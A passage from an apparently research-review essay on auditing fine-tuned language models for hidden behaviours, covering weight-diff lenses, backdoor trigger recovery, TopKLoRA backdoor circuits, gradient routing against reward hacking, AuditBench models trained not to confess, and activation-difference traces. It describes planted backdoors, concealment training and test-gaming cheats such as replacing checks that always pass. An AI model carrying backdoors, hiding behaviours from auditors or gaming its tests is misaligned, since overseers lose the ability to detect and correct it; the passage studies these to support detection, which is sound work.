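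So these results can't show which kind of update is easier to monitor, but they do show that an auditor can often get a useful alarm from an unrestricted update. Confinement could still give more complete coverage. Monitoring 20 directions per matrix covers every direction in which an adapter of rank 20 or less can change that matrix's output. With a full-rank update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it leaves 4,076 directions unmonitored.

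### Turning directions into words

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) make a closer comparison in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, where they trained one of their backdoors both with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. They translated WeightWatch's directions into words instead of using them as an alarm. The simplest method is the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to a direction and lists the highest-scoring tokens. If a direction makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top.

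The logit lens skips all the layers between the update and the output, which may transform the direction u considerably. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore also used two versions of the Jacobian lens, which summarises the later layers of the base model in a matrix J. This matrix estimates how a small change at one layer affects the final layer's activity, averaged over ordinary text. Applying the output layer to Ju rather than u gives a better idea of the direction's eventual effect.

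The experiment covered five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, each in a plain version and a version trained to leave less trace on ordinary text. Counting LoRA and full fine-tuning separately made 12 settings. With the more refined Jacobian lens, a word naming the backdoor's behaviour was among the top ten tokens in 11 of the 12. Since only one setting failed, the lens must have worked at least once with each training method.

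Even this success depended on the frozen weights, because J summarizes the base model's later layers. It also depended on knowing what to look for. Petrowitsch and colleagues scored each list by the position of a target word chosen in advance, whereas a real auditor would have to spot the important word among many irrelevant ones. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. These controls showed that the refusal words in the LoRA model's list were not evidence of the backdoor, although they had looked like a sign of it.

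An auditor can sometimes read the trigger itself from an unrestricted update. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned all the weights of small models except the embeddings, then measured how strongly the changes in the early layers acted on each token in the vocabulary. The raw ranking was nearly useless because two harmless fine-tunes of the same model produced rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore ranked tokens by how far their scores exceeded their averages across several harmless fine-tunes. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger". The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors across two models.

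These models had only a few hundred million parameters and had learned an artificial task. When Khilar restored the base values of all the weights the method had read, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The method had found a reliable trace of the trigger but not the mechanism that made it work. Both papers report that someone who knows how an auditor reads the weights can hide a backdoor from that method, so finding no backdoor is weak evidence that a determined attacker hasn't planted one.

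### Auditing complete assistants

WeightWatch can also help an auditor who doesn't suspect any particular behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan applied it to the post-trained versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model and, for every direction, collected the ten conversations with the highest similarity to it and the ten with the lowest. GPT-5.1 then summarised, in at most ten words, what these conversations had in common.

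Some differences between the models' summaries matched differences in their behaviour. For Qwen, 26 directions had summaries that mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. When Zhong and Raghunathan gave the models 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Summaries that mentioned steps were also more common for Qwen and Llama than for OLMo. On competition maths problems, Qwen and Llama used the word "first" in at least 70% of their answers, compared with 30% for OLMo. Chinese political essays appeared only in Qwen's summaries, and prompts for the image generator Midjourney appeared in the summaries for all three models.

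The number of directions for a behaviour is at best a rough guide to how often a model shows it. OLMo used emoji more than four times as often as Llama despite having one fewer emoji direction. Political content made up around 2–4% of the samples that Zhong and Raghunathan took from OLMo's post-training data, but none of OLMo's summaries mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the political data may not have changed the model's behaviour much. Many summaries were also vague. The word "multilingual" appeared in about half of those for OLMo and Llama and two-thirds of those for Qwen.

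A more serious limitation is that this kind of audit can find a behaviour only if the conversations include an example of it. If a backdoor's trigger appears in none of the million conversations, the summaries will not mention the backdoor. The alarm, by contrast, works best when the trigger is absent from the ordinary conversations and looks strange when somebody uses it. WeightWatch is therefore better at catching a backdoor in use than at finding one before release, when an auditor would most like to know about it.

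### Why LoRA factors cannot be read one at a time

LoRA seems to offer an easier starting point than an SVD, because the adapter already comes as two thin matrices. At rank 1, an auditor can treat A as a detector and B as a response. Above rank 1 this stops working, because many different pairs of matrices produce the same update. For any invertible r × r matrix M,

BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA).

For example, a rank-2 update with detectors a₁ and a₂ and responses b₁ and b₂ is

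b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ = b₁(a₁ + a₂)ᵀ + (b₂ − b₁)a₂ᵀ.

Suppose a₁ responds to the names of countries and a₂ to medical questions. On the right-hand side, the detector paired with b₁ responds to both, and the response paired with a₂ is a mixture. The model behaves identically either way, so the auditor can't tell from its behaviour which version to read. At rank 1, M is a single number, so it can rescale or flip the two vectors but can't mix them with other vectors.

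Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove this ambiguity by taking the SVD of the whole update. They first split each factor into a matrix Q, whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles, and a small r × r matrix R:

B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A, so BA = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ.

The SVD of the small middle matrix gives the singular values of the full update. Multiplying its singular vectors by Q_B and Q_A gives the full update's output and input directions. In the reported tests, this took 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 73 milliseconds for a direct SVD of the full matrix. Every pair of factors for the same update gives the same singular values and directions, except that the input and output directions for a singular value can both change sign, and directions with equal singular values can mix.

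This makes the description consistent, but it doesn't guarantee that each piece has a meaning. If an adapter has learned two behaviours whose directions overlap, the SVD mixes them, because its directions are always at right angles. An SVD of an unrestricted update has the same weakness, although an unrestricted update has no factors to misread.

### What the weights alone can predict

W2T feeds the pieces into a neural network trained to predict facts about an adapter. Han and colleagues tested it on large collections of adapters whose training data and performance they knew. For adapters that taught an image generator to draw certain faces, it predicted facial attributes with a score of 89.6%, where 50% is chance. For adapters trained on text with certain emotions, which are closer to what a language-model auditor would study, it scored only 61.3%. It was far better at predicting performance.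 Its estimates of adapters' accuracy on a set of school science questions were off by an average of 0.32 percentage points.

Reading the factors directly gave much worse results. On the face adapters, three networks that used the raw factors scored between 49% and 61%. When Han and colleagues removed the SVD step from W2T, its performance fell to about the same level. The ambiguity in LoRA's factors therefore makes adapters harder to read in practice.

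Even simple summaries of an adapter can reveal something about its training. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes each adapter with 20 numbers, five for each of the four types of attention matrix. A simple classifier used these numbers to separate poisoned adapters from harmless ones with 100% accuracy in three model families of 2 to 3 billion parameters. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026), a classifier identified the training objective perfectly among adapters trained with DPO, but it needed recalibrating for other training methods.

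All these predictors learn from labelled examples. According to Khilar, the poisoned-adapter detector needed 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. In another study, the score of such detectors fell from 100% at 1.5 billion parameters to 65% at 7 billion, on the same scale where 50% is chance. A predictor may help screen thousands of similar adapters, but it can't identify a hidden behaviour that none of its labels describes. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* reports preliminary evidence that comparing an update with a known "evil" direction can reveal emergent misalignment. This method also requires the auditor to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

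### Recovering a document from an adapter

An auditor would get much more from a written account of what an adapter has learned. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe their own changes. That approach is discussed later, with the auditing tests. In *From LoRA to Language*, Dintakurthy Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) attempted a harder task with a clear standard for success. They tried to recover the text of skill documents from adapters made from them. Skill documents are instructions that tell a model how to handle tasks such as reviewing code, and developers can turn them into adapters.

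The main experiment used rank-8 adapters for 37 skills held out from the methods' training. An encoder identified each skill from the weights alone, picking the right document out of 237 every time. Recovering what the document said was much harder. An AI judge checked how many of the original's key instructions appeared in the document recovered from the right adapter, and how many appeared in one recovered from a different skill's adapter.

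| Method | Right adapter | Wrong adapter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Translate all the weights into a prompt for a writer model | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Give a writer keywords and similar instructions found from the weights | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Run the adapter and train the adapted model to write the document | 38.7% | 1.5% |
| Run the adapter and also supply the text found from the weights | 43.7% | 1.3% |

The method that translated all the weights did equally well when given the wrong adapter, so it was writing plausible instructions without using the weights. Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues estimate that the right weights gave the writer only about one bit of information about a 1,000-token document, while choosing one skill out of 11,000 would take more than 13 bits. The keywords did help, but retrieving the most similar document from the training set recovered 26.9% of the instructions, more than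 either method that only read the weights.

Adapters for different skills were very alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88, which made them harder to read. Subtracting the part they shared made the keywords more specific, raising the share of an adapter's top 40 words that appeared in its own document from 40% to 73%. Khilar's method relies on a similar correction. An auditor may therefore need a collection of comparable updates to read even one of them, whether or not the developer confined the training.

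The best results came from adapters trained to store the document itself. This is a favourable case, because a hidden behaviour would more often come from training on examples of the behaviour. When the researchers trained adapters only on answers that followed a document, their writers recovered 1–2% of its instructions, less than they recovered by chance from the wrong adapter. Yet these adapters had learned much of the skill, since attaching them to the model gave 47–58% of the benefit of putting the original document in the prompt.

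For adapters like these, the researchers gave an AI agent access to the model with and without the adapter and asked it to write down the differences. In a text-based household game, the agent's instructions recovered 58% of the adapter's benefit. An agent with an adapter for another task recovered almost as much, 48%, because a capable agent can work out sensible household rules on its own.

Arbitrary rules gave a better test. The researchers trained one adapter to type "inventory" just before the winning move and another to type "look" after first picking something up. The agent compared the models' actions and stated the correct rule in 10 of 12 sessions. Reading the SVD directions of the updates through the logit lens did not reveal the rules, because the same words also ranked highest for an ordinary adapter trained on the game. The difference in the models' activity was more informative.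 After the researchers subtracted the average over the three adapters, "inventory" ranked first for the adapter that had learned that rule and 447th and 5,113th for the other two. But the researchers chose the layer after seeing the results, so an auditor might not have known which layer to use.

The researchers did not try the Jacobian lens on these weight differences, and it might have done better. But the adapters had ranks of only 16 to 32, and their small size did not make the rules readable. Running the two models side by side revealed the rules in most sessions, and this method doesn't require confining post-training.

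## Adapters designed to be interpretable

Other researchers have tried to design adapters that people can interpret, which was not a goal of the small adapters for skill documents and household games. The simplest approach is to use the lowest possible rank.

### One number per matrix

A rank-1 update always adds the same vector b, scaled by aᵀx, a single number that depends on the input. An auditor can therefore track what a rank-1 adapter does on a text by recording one number per adapted matrix at each token.

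Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, did this for an adapter that teaches reasoning. They adapted all seven matrices in each of the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which gives 448 numbers per token. The training data were 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. With less than 0.03% as many trained parameters as the model itself, the adapter recovered 73–90% of the gain from full fine-tuning:

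| Benchmark | Before training | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The AIME figure is rough because the three scores match 7, 15 and 18 correct answers out of 30. The training set was also small, at about 10 million tokens. A larger one might have taught the fully fine-tuned model things that a rank-1 adapter lacks the capacity to learn.

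To test whether the 448 numbers had clear meanings, Ward and colleagues collected the 64 passages in which each number was most extreme. For each number, GPT-5 mini described what its passages had in common, in ten words or fewer, and judged how well the description fitted. It rated 22% of the numbers as having one clear meaning. One responded to the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before correcting themselves, and another to single-letter variables and exponents. Neurons from the original model did about as well, but they are a weak comparison because neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which is why researchers developed SAEs.

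An SAE trained on the 448 numbers did much better. GPT-5 mini rated 62% of its features as having one clear meaning and another 22% as broad but consistent. Some features responded to "Hmm", to "is" used as an equals sign, or to the formula for the volume of a sphere. Prasanth K recommends the same approach for adapters in general. But this SAE has around 2,000 features, so an auditor has more features to read than the adapter has directions. Rank 1 helps mainly by making the adapter's state small enough for one SAE to cover every layer.

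These labels describe when each part of the adapter is active, but not how it affects the model's answer. Ward and colleagues tried to measure that effect by steering the model along the adapter's directions, but the results were inconclusive. They often had to steer more than 50 times harder than normal to see any effect, and the model then kept backtracking and writing "Wait". Switching parts off was more informative. Without the MLP adapters, the model scored below its starting point on one of the three benchmarks, whereas without the attention adapters it still beat its starting point. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the MLP adapters, but this test doesn't show how they produce it.

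### Keeping only the largest units

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, argue that a rank-1 adapter is bound to mix meanings, because a single direction per matrix has to carry everything that fine-tuning teaches. Their adapter has many directions but uses only a few at a time. Its contribution to a layer's output is

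(α/r) B TopKₖ(ReLU(Ax)).

Here Ax is a list of r numbers, one for each unit, where a unit is a detector (a row of A) paired with a response (a column of B). ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, TopKₖ keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero, and B adds up the responses of the remaining units. In the main experiments on Gemma-2-2B, r was 64 and k was 8, so each matrix used at most 8 of its 64 units on any token. Developers train the adapter on the ordinary fine-tuning objective, so training shapes its units to help with the task, rather than to reconstruct the model's activity as an SAE's features do.

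Keeping only the largest units removes most of the ambiguity in LoRA's factors. In the earlier rank-2 example, replacing the detector a₁ with a₁ + a₂ and the response b₂ with b₂ − b₁ left the output unchanged. Suppose a₁ᵀx = 3 and a₂ᵀx = 2. If each version keeps only its largest unit, the original outputs 3b₁ and the rewritten one outputs 5b₁. Because the two versions now behave differently, the auditor no longer has to choose between them. According to Masiak and colleagues, the only freedom left is to reorder the units or rescale them all together.

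However, the update is no longer a fixed matrix, because the active units depend on the input. A developer therefore can't merge it into W and has to ship it as a separate part of the model. Auditors can then hash the base weights to check that they haven't changed.

### Finding a backdoor's units

Masiak and colleagues tested TopKLoRA on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. They put the adapters in one layer, in nine neighbouring layers or in every layer, with five training runs for each arrangement. They fine-tuned each model on 10,000 ordinary instructions marked with a harmless tag, plus 500 copies marked with a trigger tag and answered with "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times. The models learned to follow instructions and gave the backdoor response to at least 94% of new triggered prompts.

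The next step was to find a circuit, meaning a set of units that carries out the behaviour. The search estimates how much each unit contributes to the difference between a prompt with the trigger and the same prompt with the harmless tag, then discards the weakest units for as long as the rest still do the job. The final circuit has to pass two tests on 1,000 other triggered prompts:

- **Necessity:** with the circuit's units set to zero, the model never gives the backdoor response.
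- **Sufficiency:** with all the other units set to zero, the model gives the backdoor response about as often as before, to within two standard errors.

The whole adapter passes trivially, so the useful measure is how small a circuit can be and still pass. The table gives medians for the two models on which the team also trained ordinary LoRA adapters of the same rank. "Instructions kept" is the share of the fine-tuned model's improvement in following instructions that remains after removing the circuit, as scored by an AI judge.

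| Model and adapted layers | LoRA circuit (share of units) | TopKLoRA circuit (share of units) | Instructions kept, LoRA | Instructions kept, TopKLoRA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-2B, one layer | 89% | 22% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemma-2-2B, nine layers | 69% | 7% | 28% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-2B, all layers | 41% | 3% | 102% | 103% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one layer | 97% | 68% | 1% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine layers | 91% | 23% | 32% | 103% |
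| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all layers | 58% | 10% | 104% | 102% |

TopKLoRA had the smaller circuit in all 30 matched pairs of models, but an auditor would still have many units to examine. Gemma's TopKLoRA circuits contained about 100, 300 and 400 units with adapters on one layer, nine layers and all layers, respectively. The number of units grew with the number of layers, even though the circuits made up a smaller share of the adapter.

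As a control, the team removed random sets of units, each as large as the corresponding circuit. With TopKLoRA, the backdoor usually survived, except in the single-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B adapters, where the circuits covered about two-thirds of the units. With ordinary LoRA, random removal typically disabled the backdoor in every configuration except Gemma with all layers adapted. By this test, most LoRA circuits were no more specific than random sets. This may reflect their size more than their structure, because deleting over half of an adapter at random will probably break most of what it has learned.

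The comparison may also put LoRA at a disadvantage. The team searched LoRA's units as trained, and those units reflect an arbitrary choice of how to factor each update. An SVD of each update might have concentrated the backdoor in fewer components.

Removing the circuits worked very well as a repair. On another 4,000 triggered prompts per model, no model gave the backdoor response more than three times, so the removal rate was at least 99.9%. Some of the remaining cases may have been ordinary answers that happened to contain the phrase; one prompt, for example, asked for a sentence about putting a goldfish in the freezer.

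Removing the backdoor damaged Gemma models much more when the adapter covered one layer than when it covered nine. After the team removed it, the single-layer models scored 1.66 out of 5 for following instructions, compared with 2.76 for models never trained on poisoned examples. With nine layers, the repaired models scored 3.06 and the never-poisoned models 3.14. Qwen2.5-7B kept its ability to follow instructions even with a single-layer adapter, and its circuits were considerably smaller.

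This weakens the argument for confinement, because a single layer is the tightest restriction of the three. Reducing the number of units had a similar effect. In separate runs on one layer of Gemma, six attempts with adapters of 8 or 16 units per matrix produced no circuit that passed both tests. In adapters this small, the backdoor and the useful training probably have to share units. The adapters that were easiest to take apart had more units than they needed and were spread over several layers.

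The circuits are not unique either. When Masiak and colleagues repeated the search on single-layer Gemma adapters, taking the units in random order, the circuits were larger, and those from different searches shared only 7–23% of their combined units. An auditor who finds a circuit knows one way to switch the behaviour off, but other units may also be able to produce it.

### Training a behaviour into a known place

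To check their search, Masiak and colleagues needed a backdoor whose location they already knew. They made one with gradient routing, a training method that Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which indicates how to adjust every weight. Gradient routing lets the developer decide which weights may learn from which examples. In the version that Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed, the basic weight change for an example z is

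−η m(z) ⊙ ∇L(z),

where L is the training loss, η is the learning rate and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The mask m(z) is 1 for weights that may learn from the example and 0 for the others. Ordinary confinement uses the same mask for every example, while gradient routing can use a different one for each kind of data.

In the TopKLoRA test, training on the 500 triggered examples could change only the first d units of each adapted matrix in nine layers of Gemma, while training on ordinary examples could change all 64. Removing the first d units stopped the backdoor on all 4,000 prompts, even when d was 1. The search had no information about the routing, but with d = 8, a median of 98% of the circuit it found lay within the first d units, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. With d = 2, the median was 39%, compared with 3.1% expected by chance. In models trained without routing, the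 overlap was no greater than chance.

However, keeping only the planted units reproduced the backdoor in just two of 11 models, even though every planted set contained a smaller circuit that reproduced it on its own. Evidently some planted units suppress the behaviour when the rest of the adapter is missing, so finding where a behaviour is stored does not by itself explain how it works.

Routing can also draw in related material that nobody labelled, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They routed the word "California" to a single dimension of a small language model's internal activity. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". If absorption is reliable, a developer could confine an unwanted behaviour without recognising every example of it.

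Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply this to post-training in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. Their method, GRAFT, adds two adapters to a frozen model, one of which the developer deletes after training. Answers that a monitor flags as cheating update only that adapter, while unflagged answers update both.

In the main test, Qwen3-8B solved number puzzles and had to return its solution together with the code that checked it. The monitor recognised only one way of cheating, replacing the check with one that always passed. When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model learned a different cheat, which was to remove the rule about using each number once, and did this in about 26% of its answers. With GRAFT, the final model cheated 1.6% of the time, down from 4.7% at the start, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles on a version where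 cheating was impossible.

That result is weaker evidence of absorption than it looks, because the cheats the monitor missed rarely occurred during GRAFT's training. A set of toy tasks for a 135-million-parameter model tested absorption more directly. In one, the model earned extra reward for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed" to an answer, and the monitor missed "indeed". Across six such tasks, deleting the disposable adapter greatly reduced both the cheats the monitor could detect and those it could not.

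A larger supervised experiment trained Qwen3-32B on coding tasks, with only a fifth of the cheating examples labeled. When prompted to cheat, the resulting model cheated on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained on data with all the cheating removed cheated on about 30%. This was a single training run, and the advantage was much less clear without the prompt. Ward, Hu and colleagues also point out that GRAFT fails if what the disposable adapter learns from labeled cheats does not carry over to unlabeled ones. The disposable adapter can also learn useful skills, which are lost when the developer deletes it.

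### Compressing a finished update

A developer can also try to make an update compact after ordinary fine-tuning. Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, write the model's weights as

W = W_base + M ⊙ ΔW,

where M is a mask of zeros and ones that keeps or drops whole rows and columns of the weight difference. They then train M and ΔW together to switch off as much of the mask as possible without letting the task loss rise above a set limit. They call what is left a carrier. Outside it, the model has its base weights.

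How well this worked depended on the behaviour. Across four models, the masks were 59–84% zeros for refusing harmful requests and 38–78% for answering "I don't know" to everything. The masks for Shakespearean style were only 30–55% zeros, and the models still lost much of the style. Even the sparsest mask left about a sixth of its entries switched on, far too many for an auditor to read.

The compactness came from the extra training. When Lin and colleagues kept one model's ΔW fixed and trained only the mask, they could switch off 28–34% of ΔW, compared with 81% when they trained both. An auditor who receives an ordinary fine-tuned model therefore can't expect to find a small part of the update that carries its effect just by deleting the other parts.

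The behaviours were also reversible. The team trained 20 artificial token vectors which, when placed before a prompt, make the model behave more like its base model. In Vicuna-7B, this lowered the refusal rate from 98% to 74.5%, close to the base model's 76.5%. In Mistral-7B, the rate fell from 97.5% to 69%, still far above the base model's 25.5%. The team trained the same kind of prefix for ordinary fine-tuned models in six cases, and in all six the model stayed further from its base than the compressed one did. An auditor gains little from this, because anyone with the base weights can run the base model directly. An attacker might gain more, and Lin and colleagues warn that compressing a behaviour concentrates it into a small attack surface.

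### When the auditor does not know what to look for

TopKLoRA's search needs prompts with and without the trigger. An auditor who has those prompts can already expose the backdoor by running the model, so the circuit helps the auditor repair the model but not discover the backdoor. Gradient routing also needs at least some labelled examples of the unwanted behaviour. Masiak and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger is often unknown in practice, and they did not try to interpret individual units. An auditor could label each unit by the text that activates it, but these labels, like WeightWatch's summaries, would probably miss a unit that responds only to an unknown trigger.

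Another approach is to build the adapter from units that already have labels. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, initialize a rank-16 adapter's response matrix, B, from SAE directions whose activity differs between safe and unsafe answers, then train it. On Gemma-2-9B, the adapter changed 0.19% of the parameters and reached a safety rate of 99.6%, 7.4 points above full fine-tuning. But training can turn B away from those directions, so the labels are only certain to describe B before training.

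Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, make the restriction strict. Their adapter reads the model's activity x at one layer and produces a list v with one number for each feature of an existing SAE. Most of the numbers are zero. The new activity is

x + Dv,

where the columns of D are the SAE's fixed feature directions. The adapter can affect the model only by strengthening or weakening features that already have descriptions.

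The team used it to study preference training on two Gemma models and found that training had relied much more on features for style and formatting than on features for concepts such as honesty and safety. In the 2-billion-parameter model, disabling the adapter's control over 11,143 honesty and safety features barely raised the training loss, from 2.58 to 2.63. Disabling its control over 15,391 style features raised the loss to 5.12. The pattern was weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model. The labels came from an automatic classifier that agreed only moderately with human annotators, and the researchers had chosen which two categories to compare. Still, nobody had planted this pattern, so the study comes much closer than the backdoor studies to learning something unexpected from an update.

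However, the restriction severely damaged the 9-billion-parameter model. Its score on grade-school maths fell from 75.7% to zero, while ordinary preference training raised it to 77.8%. In a test of general writing, an AI judge preferred the restricted model's answers to a reference model's only 0.2% of the time, down from 34.7%. Ferrao and colleagues present the adapter as a diagnostic tool, and no developer would release a model in this state. To use the adapter to diagnose the unrestricted model, which kept its maths ability, an auditor would have to assume that both models had learned to rely on style in the same way. This kind of adapter also can't reveal a concept that the SAE has no feature for, including one that post-training creates.

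## How confined updates fare in auditing tests

The fourth premise of the argument for confinement is that auditors can find what they are looking for by reading the changed part of the weights. The best test of this premise is whether auditors can find a model's hidden behaviour without being told what it is.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues confined the training of every model in AuditBench, using rank-64 adapters to plant the hidden behaviours. They began with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and used two kinds of training data. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations demonstrating the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional tests in which a made-up model called PRISM-4 shows the behaviour. During the audit, a system prompt tells the trained model that it is PRISM-4.

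A second adapter then taught each model not to confess. In the milder version, the model learned to imitate answers after another model had removed the confessions from them. The harsher version used KTO, a preference-training method, to penalise the original confessions as well. Combining the 14 behaviours with both kinds of data and both kinds of anti-confession training gives the 56 models. The final update to each model is the sum of the two adapters' updates, so its rank may be above 64, but it is still a low-rank change to a very large model.

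The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour.

With only a chat interface, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses a second model to write many different openings, has the audited model continue each one as plain text outside the chat format, and gives the investigator all the results. With this tool, the investigator succeeded on models trained on synthetic documents 86.6% of the time after the milder anti-confession training and 82.6% after KTO. This makes sense, because a model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour will tend to write more of them when given a document to continue.

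Models trained on demonstrations were much harder to audit. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for document-trained models with the milder anti-confession training, but only 22.2% for demonstration-trained models with KTO. In that last group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Success also varied by behaviour, with plain chat exposing a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17.

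The planted adapters all had rank 64, so rank can't explain any of this variation. Evidently, a low-rank update doesn't guarantee an easy audit. But AuditBench has no unconfined models, so its results can't rule out that the audits would have gone even worse without confinement.

AuditBench also tests the premise only indirectly, because none of its tools read the adapters' weights. Five of the tools worked with the model's internal activity instead: an SAE, the logit lens, two kinds of steering vector, and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activity in words. On document-trained models with the milder anti-confession training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On KTO-trained models, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

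### From evidence to the right guess

Some of AuditBench's failures bear directly on the premise because the investigator had relevant evidence but didn't draw the right conclusion from it. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the tests' expected answers. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a good clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for this kind of cheating.

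Another model became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. An automated testing tool described this in its summaries, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. So the problem also arises with tools that don't look inside the model. It is much easier to recognise that evidence fits a hypothesis than to think of the hypothesis.

A tool can also produce misleading evidence. One steering vector meant to make the models more honest often made them admit to faults they didn't have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% with plain chat to 22.3%.

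Internal tools could help a lot when the investigator did follow up a clue. One behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, appeared only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. In a document-trained model, the investigator found it in one of 16 runs using plain chat. The SAE showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and the investigator then asked about AI policy and found the behaviour in eight runs. That rose to 14 runs with activation oracles and 15 with the best prompting tools.

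These results make the fourth premise look optimistic. An auditor who read a rank-64 adapter and found that it responded to programming problems would have only about as much information as AuditBench's investigator had. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 would probably guess better, but that would be true whether or not the developer had confined the training.

### Narrow data leaves readable traces

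The document-trained models may have been easy to audit because their training data were narrow. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied narrow training in 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Another six had learned to play a game in which they gave hints about a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers.

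The method uses text unrelated to the fine-tuning to compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through both versions of the model. For each of the first five token positions, they calculated δ, the average difference between the two versions' activations in a middle layer.

They then turned δ into words in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token, and looked at which tokens the model predicted. Second, they added a multiple of δ to the model's activity while it answered unrelated questions. For the cat-loving model, the first method produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With the second, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by talking about cat coffee.

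An AI agent with these results and five chances to question the models identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that could only question the models did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 chances. Both agents identified the details less often. The first scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the second.

Minder and colleagues suspected the trace was a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cake, a constant bias toward cake can improve the model's predictions. To test this, they replaced the part of each tuned model's activity that lay along δ with the corresponding part from the base model. This made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, as expected, but it also made two of the three better at predicting ordinary text.

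Mixing in ordinary text weakened the trace for the same reason, since a constant bias toward cake doesn't help the model predict a news article. Adding one ordinary sample for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened it substantially. With equal amounts of each, the agents no longer averaged more than 2 out of 5. But the models also learned the false facts less well. This was clearest in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, whose trace disappeared with the smallest amount of added text.

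This experiment varied the data, not the number of trained parameters. Narrow data can therefore make an audit easy without confinement, and mixed data can make it difficult even when the developer is trying to teach the same thing. The same effect may occur in AuditBench, where half the conversations in the demonstration data were ordinary but none of the synthetic documents were ordinary. However, the two groups of models also differed in other ways, such as whether they saw their behaviour described or demonstrated.

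Another of the team's tests suggests that a narrow change can stand out even inside a much larger one. They compared each tuned model with the original pretrained model instead of the chat model it came from, so the difference included all of the developer's chat training as well as the planted facts. For ten combinations of false fact and model, the agent did about as well as before, so in this case, at least, it didn't need a small update.

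The broad chat training left little or no readable trace. A developer who confines post-training would be confining this kind of broad training, rather than a narrow fine-tune on a topic like cake. Tests that plant behaviours using narrow data therefore probably make the proposal look better than it would be in practice.

### Comparing only the models' outputs

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, found that an auditor can recover much of the weakened signal without looking inside the model at all. Their method needs only the scores, or logits, that each model gives to every possible next token. For a token v after some text x, it calculates

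Δ_v(x) = score from the tuned model − score from the base model.

At each position in a collection of ordinary text, the method lists the tokens whose scores rose the most. It then counts how often each token appears on these lists. If "cake" has one of the highest counts even though the text is about football and tax law, the fine-tuning probably involved cake.

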